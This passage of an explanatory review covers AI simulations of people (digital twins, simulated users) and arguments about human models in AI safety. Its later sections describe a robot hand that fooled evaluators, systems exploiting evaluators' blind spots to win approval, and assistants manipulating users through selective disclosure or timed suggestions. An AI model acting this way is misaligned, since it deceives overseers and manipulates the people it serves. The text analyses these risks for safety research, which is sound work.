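The past answers improved the correlation but made no significant difference to accuracy compared with a label. In an example from the paper, two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Simulations from labels give both a 3, and the full twins give them 3 and 5. Every simulated answer is off by one point, but only the twins put the two people in the right order. Such twins might be of some use to a company that wants to find its keenest customers, but not to a doctor who needs to know how one patient feels.

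The two studies used different models and measures, but the choice of questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues' survey simulations were given many answers from the same survey they were predicting, though never the target answer. In an earlier analysis of 100 people with GPT-4o, removing every question from the same part of the survey as the target lowered accuracy from 64 to 60 per cent. Peng and colleagues asked about topics much less related to their twins' data. Knowing how someone feels about abortion in one situation helps predict her view of it in another, but may not help much in predicting her view of hiring algorithms.

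Both teams also checked whether accuracy differed between groups. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In Park and colleagues' study, the accuracy gap between political groups fell from 7.9 percentage points when the simulations used a label to 5.2 when they used the interview and survey. The groups differed by the same 5.2 points in how consistently they answered two weeks apart. The gaps by education and income also shrank.

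Park and two others on the team founded a company that sells AI simulations of people, and a fourth team member holds shares in it. The team designed the study before the company existed but revised the study afterwards. They reported unflattering results for economic games, which suggests that they did not hide the method's failures.

### Accuracy for averages, spread and patterns

Richer information helped with group-level results too. The table compares the real participants in Park and colleagues' study with two kinds of simulation.

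| Measure | People | Label | Interview and survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Correlation between pairs of answers | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

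The correlation between attitudes and ideology is close to a direct measure of caricature. Real conservatives hold plenty of opinions that don't fit the label, but in the label-based simulations, ideology predicted people's attitudes more than twice as well as it really does. Using the interview and survey removed 60 per cent of this exaggeration.

The exaggerated experimental effects could lead researchers to recruit too few participants. The number of participants an experiment needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a researcher who trusted an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed. The simulations did rank the five effects in roughly the right order of size, though five experiments are too few to tell how reliable this is.

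Peng and colleagues' twins were off by 0.35 standard deviations on average. The researchers roughly calculate that this makes the average of all the twins about as accurate as asking ten people. Adding more twins would not help much, because they tend to be wrong in the same direction. For example, the twins' answers showed more trust in other people and more willingness to accept hiring algorithms than their human counterparts' answers did.

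The twins' answers were less spread out than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were also closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave with no information about the person (a distance of 0.175) than to the answers of the people they represented (0.252), and closest to the simulations from labels (0.132). So even with a detailed description of each person, GPT-4.1 answered mostly as it would have for anyone with the same demographics. Claude Opus 5.5 did better on a similar check. When it was given an interview and survey, its answers matched the real person's 73 per cent of the time and those of a simulation of nobody in particular 64 per cent of the time.

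### Newer models

Newer models predict individuals' answers more accurately, at least when given rich information about them. In a test that used 50 of Park and colleagues' participants and the same prompt throughout, GPT-6.1 Sol's interview-based simulations matched people's answers about 70 per cent of the time, 5 percentage points more often than GPT-4o's. Claude Opus 5.5 did as well as GPT-6.1 Sol. The participants matched their own earlier answers 80 per cent of the time.

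With labels alone, the newer model's answers varied less. Opus 5.5 had 70 per cent of people's spread, compared with 94 per cent for GPT-4o, although Opus matched individuals slightly more often (60.4 per cent against 56.2). This looks like the conflict in the bus-tax example, with Opus keeping closer to the most likely answer for each label. Some of GPT-4o's variety was probably noise, since it was less consistent when it answered the same question twice. With the interview and survey, the spreads were similar, at 91 per cent for GPT-4o and 87 per cent for Opus.

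Peng and colleagues also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, did worse.

Other tests from 2026 are mostly discouraging. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large US election survey and found weak results for subgroups and severe sensitivity to prompt wording. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns), simulated answers came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models and more data did not help. Verasight, which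 published the study, is a survey firm with a commercial interest in real respondents, but the pattern is plausible because the models' training data probably included many polls about the president.

Caricature has therefore shrunk where researchers give a current model a lot of relevant information about each person. There is little evidence that it has shrunk where the model gets only a demographic label, which is the easiest kind of simulation to make. CoMPosT measured exaggeration in GPT-4's simulations, so its scores don't show whether current models simulating a nonbinary person still write about that person's identity when the topic is computers.

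### Simulated users for testing and training AI systems

Developers also use simulated people to test AI systems that will later talk to real ones. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) does this for AI interviewers like the one in Park and colleagues' study. It has three settings, based on published interview studies of weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of generative AI at work. Each setting has 30 simulated participants, each with a memory bank and a simple persona that matches the demographics of the original study. None of them represents a particular real participant.

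Simulated participants who all have the typical attitude may be enough to show whether an interviewer covers its topics, but they are less suitable for showing how it copes with unusual people. Suppose 3 in 30 real participants would refuse to discuss their weight until they trusted the interviewer. If the simulation gives everyone the typical attitude, all 30 simulated participants will talk freely, and an interviewer that would upset the reluctant participants will pass the test.

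The damage could be greater in training because the system adapts to its simulated users. A chatbot that practised only with typical users might be poorly prepared for others, like the Overcooked agents that had trained only with skilled partners. Testing it with the same kind of simulated user wouldn't reveal the problem.

Developers can look for this problem by comparing simulated users' answers with real people's, including how much the answers vary. *InterviewSim* (2026) applies a version of this check to specific individuals, building simulations from publicly available interviews and testing them on answers it held back. People with many published interviews are probably unusual, and a language model may already have been trained on text about them, so good results for them might not carry over to a care worker who has never given an interview.

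## Proposals to leave human models out or to improve them

A more accurate simulated user would give a chatbot better practice at helping people, but also give a deceptive chatbot better practice at fooling them. Partly because of this risk, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urge AI safety researchers to put more work into designs that have no human model. They are writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They use "human model" broadly, to include a network that only predicts whether people would approve of an outcome.

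### Why approval becomes weaker evidence

Suppose an AGI system designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its developers first run it in isolation on invented city data, then on more unusual data to see if it still works. The plans look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. The developers must then decide whether to run the system on the real city's data and build the network it designs.

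Kumar and Garrabrant would trust a system's plan for a transport network more if the system had no human model. People want a good network, but the developers can only check whether the plan looks good to them in the time they have. A system that knows only about transport can do little to make a plan look good except make it good. If it also knows how its judges think, it can look for plans that will convince them, and a convincing bad plan may be easier to find than a good one.

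For example, suppose half of all candidate plans are good and the judges approve 90 per cent of the good ones. If they also approve 10 per cent of the bad ones, an approved plan has a 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 90 per cent chance of being good. If the system's knowledge of the judges helps it get 60 per cent of the bad plans approved, that chance falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 60 per cent. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that her marks become a worse measure of what she knows as they rise.

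Leaving out the human model doesn't completely prevent hidden flaws. Developers who spot a flaw will change the system and try again, so after many rounds they may end up with a system whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection for hidden flaws to be weaker without a human model, because it acts only when the developers reject a plan, while a system with a human model can search for convincing plans all the time.

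The transit example is convenient for the argument that human models can be left out, because a city can measure travel times and breakdowns without asking anyone whether a plan looks good. These measurements also give developers an independent check on a system that does model people. A good school curriculum has no such simple measure, so it is hard to keep human judgement out of either the design or the check.

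### Bugs, manipulation and simulated minds

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that bugs are more dangerous in a system that models what people want. Suppose a programming mistake reverses the sign of a system's objective. A system meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, but one meant to satisfy human preferences would try to bring about what people most want to avoid.

OpenAI researchers made a mistake like this while training a language model on people's ratings. A code change reversed the sign of the reward and of a term meant to keep the text natural, and the model continued to write fluently. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep at the time and found the problem only when training had finished. The case shows that a reversed sign can make a system use information about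 people's preferences to produce the output they rate lowest. The harm was small here because the model could only write text.

If a system cares about people's values, an outsider could also try to control it by threatening those people. This risk doesn't really depend on bugs, because anyone with goals can be vulnerable to threats.

The argument about manipulation is more general. A system that wants to hide its activities or break into a secure computer can do so more easily if it can predict what people will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." One objection is that a police analyst could train a simple model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, and nobody would worry that the model was close to committing a crime they couldn't solve. Garrabrant later explained that he meant this closeness was mainly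 a problem for overseers. They might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but it would be much harder to tell whether it is thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them. This version is more convincing because it doesn't require a helpful system to become manipulative by itself.

Researchers who favour better human models also acknowledge the risk. Mirsky and colleagues point out that theory of mind supports both cooperation and deception, and cite an experiment in which theory-of-mind training caused honest young children to lie. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model of one user's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could help a system choose the arguments most likely to persuade her. The system might also gradually shift her preferences towards whatever is profitable,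 and would then appear to be serving her wishes even though it had shaped them.

Another concern about very detailed models is that a simulated person might be able to suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". A corridor model with two goals and a value for beta presumably feels nothing, but a simulation that reproduced enough of a person's mind might share whatever makes people matter morally. Accurate predictions wouldn't show that it does, since a system could predict that someone will cry out in pain without feeling pain itself. The risk therefore depends on how the model works and on unresolved questions about consciousness.

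The other concern is that a human model might contain an agent that nobody intended to build. People plan ahead to achieve goals, so a search for a program that predicts them well may find one that also plans, possibly towards goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling makes this only slightly more likely.

### What it would cost to leave them out

The main reply in the comments on the post is that a system must contain a lot of information about people to do what they want. For example, picking one transit plan out of about a million takes 20 bits, because each bit halves the options and 2^20 is about a million. A rule against drastic changes might exclude three quarters of the plans, which supplies only two bits. If the other 18 bits are about what people want, a system that has them has a human model, even if nobody designed one. Removing that information would make the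 system much less useful.

Some of this information need not be about people's minds. The rules of Go define a win without describing the players, and AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape without modelling anyone. The reply is therefore strongest for tasks that nobody can specify so precisely, which probably include most of what people want from a general assistant. A transit planner, for instance, has to know which journeys people will want to make.

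Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this. They accept that it is unclear how to specify useful tasks without human models, and that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them. They also accept that copying parts of human thinking may be the best way to get good performance, and that it isn't obvious how someone who built a superhuman theorem prover would use it to make the future better. They say their arguments are not meant to be decisive.

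According to one commenter, giving up so much usefulness could work if nobody else built the more useful systems first. Countries and companies might all agree to hold back until they had solved the problems with human models. Or one developer might get far enough ahead to stop everyone else, and then show restraint itself. Its system would have to help it reach that position without predicting how society would respond, so people would have to make the plan themselves and use the system only for narrow purposes, such as inventing a technology. The commenter considered this second scenario particularly unlikely.

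In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in computer-generated virtual worlds would be less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. The field has since moved in the opposite direction. Today's chatbots learn from huge amounts of human text, so developers who wanted to leave human models out would have to remove ones the chatbots had already learned.

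Research on safety methods that don't depend on human models, such as containment and ways to interrupt a system safely, could still be valuable as a backup, and Kumar and Garrabrant want more of it. Suppose two safeguards each fail 20 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both will fail 4 per cent of the time, but if both rely on the same faulty human model, they may fail together 20 per cent of the time. Complete independence from human models is hard to achieve, however. A limit on side effects has to cover flooding a street but not displacing an air molecule, and that distinction reflects what people care about.

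Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should decide early whether to use human models, because such models are worth building only if they are built very well.

### Modelling what an evaluator believes

A system that models people well has to allow for their being wrong about what they have seen. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which human evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was grasping it, so the evaluators gave positive feedback. The training method treated this feedback as approval of what the hand had done, whereas Lang and Forré propose treating it as approval of what the evaluators thought the hand had done.

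They describe each piece of AI behaviour by its features, such as whether a program works and whether it has a security flaw. Let t be a list of how strongly each feature is truly present, b a list of how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and R a list of how much she values each feature. Then

true value = t · R

evaluator's score = b · R

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The designers know t, b and her scores, and want to work out R.

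In a simplified version of one of their examples, an evaluator scores three working programs. She values a working program at 2 and a security flaw at −5, but the designers don't know these values.

| Program | Has a flaw | She believes it has a flaw | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 2 |
| B | Yes | No | 2 |
| C | Yes | Yes | −3 |

If the designers assume that she notices everything, they have to explain why she scored B and C differently even though they have the same features. The estimate that minimises the squared errors values a flaw at −2.5, half its true value. If the designers take her beliefs into account, they can see that she gave B a 2 because she thought it was safe. Comparing A with C then shows that a flaw lowers the score by 5 points, so the true value of B is −3.

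Without Program C, any value for a flaw would fit her scores, even a positive one, and a system trained on the result might learn to add security flaws.

In general, the designers can recover the true value of every behaviour if no change to R can alter a true value without also altering at least one of her scores. Lang and Forré call a belief model with this property complete. The designers can guarantee it by showing her a wide enough range of behaviour that every possible t is a weighted sum of the b lists. She has to notice each kind of flaw at least some of the time, but not every instance.

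Prior knowledge can reduce the number of examples needed. In another scenario, a child called Alice gives each story a score based on four features, which are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her scores for four suitably different stories give the designers four equations for the four unknown values she places on these features. Three stories are enough if the designers already know that her value for scariness is the negative of her value for moral lessons.

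These results assume that values add up across features, that the evaluator can give exact scores, and that the designers know what she believes. The last assumption is the hardest to meet. If the designers have to infer her beliefs from the same scores, they face the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved for planners and goals, because her score of 2 for program B could mean that she missed the flaw or that she doesn't mind flaws.

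Lang and Forré relax the assumption slightly. They prove that designers can use a different belief model, as long as it is complete and can represent every combination of true values and scores that the real one can. They suggest building it from a very capable neural network. One version receives the full record of the AI's behaviour as input, and its activations stand in for t. Another receives what the evaluator saw, and its activations stand in for b. The designers train a linear probe to predict the evaluator's scores from the second version's activations, then apply the same probe to the first's to estimate the true values.

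It is hard to give the second version the evaluator's blind spots. If she is only missing information, as with the robot hand, the designers can show the network the same video she saw. But if she misunderstands what she sees, the network has to misunderstand it too. Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version from its training. They have not tested these ideas, and they note that a network may represent the truth internally even when its answers are false. The prompt could also produce a caricature, because "a typical human evaluator" is even less specific than a demographic label.

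Evaluators have beliefs about what an AI system can do as well as what it has done. Suppose an evaluator comparing two routes for a robot prefers a short cut along a cliff because she assumes the robot will never slip. If it often slips, training it on her preference will make it perform worse. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that changing people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities changed the preferences they gave. It may therefore be easier to tell evaluators what a system can do than to model their mistakes about it.

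### Partner models that record their evidence

Lang and Forré's method interprets feedback during training, but an assistant also has to interpret people while it works with them. For this, Mirsky and colleagues propose combining a language model with an explicit partner model, which is a structured record of what a person believes, wants, intends and has committed to. The language model suggests interpretations, and the record stores the evidence for each one, how uncertain it is and how it has changed.

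Suppose an assistant organising a woman's week sees that she has turned down three morning meetings. She may dislike mornings, or she may be taking her son to school while her partner is away. If the assistant records only that she dislikes mornings, it may mistake a temporary constraint for a permanent preference. A better record would include both explanations, the probability of each, the three refusals as evidence and the date. The assistant could then use the record to find which entry to check when her partner comes home.

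A record of uncertainty also helps the assistant decide when to ask the user a question. If a badly timed meeting would waste 20 minutes of the user's time and answering a question would take one minute, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5 per cent. Mirsky and colleagues warn that too many questions make an assistant less useful, so it needs reasonably accurate probabilities.

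Mirsky and colleagues report no experiments with this design. Older systems with explicit partner models took a lot of engineering because people had to write much of the knowledge by hand. Language models can now suggest that knowledge, but someone still has to check it. Mirsky and colleagues recommend testing both whether a partner model can answer isolated questions about beliefs and whether it helps an assistant recover from misunderstandings over time and with different people.

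### Whether inspection prevents manipulation

These proposals face a dilemma, because a system with a crude model of people misinterprets them, while an accurate model can help it exploit them. Keeping the model crude does not prevent deception. The robot hand fooled its evaluators without detailed knowledge of their psychology, because training on their approval rewarded whatever looked like a grasp.

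The benefits and risks of Lang and Forré's belief model are closely connected. The differences between t and b show everything the evaluator gets wrong, so a system that could read them would know which security flaws she would miss. This knowledge could help the system deceive her if the method gets her values wrong. If the method recovers them correctly, the system gains nothing by hiding a flaw, because a hidden flaw lowers the true value as much as an obvious one. Developers could keep the belief model separate from the system they are training, though the system might still discover some of her blind spots by trial and error.

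Explicit records are better at preventing misreadings. The woman can see that the assistant thinks she dislikes mornings and correct it, which is much harder when the guess exists only in a network's activations. But reading an entry doesn't tell her how the assistant will use it. Suppose the record correctly states that she usually accepts the first option on a list. The assistant could put the best option first to save her time, or it could put a sponsor's product first. It could promote the sponsor's product without lying, because selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every disclosed fact is true, as Mirsky and colleagues point out. The explicit partner models they cite as foundations for their proposal include one from 2007 that its designers applied to "social manipulation".

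An auditor would therefore need to examine the assistant's decisions as well as its record. For example, the auditor could check whether sponsored products come first more often than their quality justifies. A dated history would also help show whether the woman's preferences changed after the assistant began recommending certain things, but it couldn't prove that the recommendations caused the change. Mirsky and colleagues suggest judging trust by whether people delegate, check and intervene appropriately rather than by whether they approve, since manipulation could produce their approval.

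Designers could also limit what the record contains, a compromise between Kumar and Garrabrant's two options. A scheduling assistant's record needs to include that the woman is busy on Thursdays, but not that she gives in easily when she is tired. This limit protects her only if the assistant's decisions depend on the record alone. The underlying language model also forms an implicit user model from her messages, and parts of it may not appear in the record. If the user model includes her tendency to agree to almost anything late at night, the assistant could start sending its suggestions at eleven, and the record would not show why.
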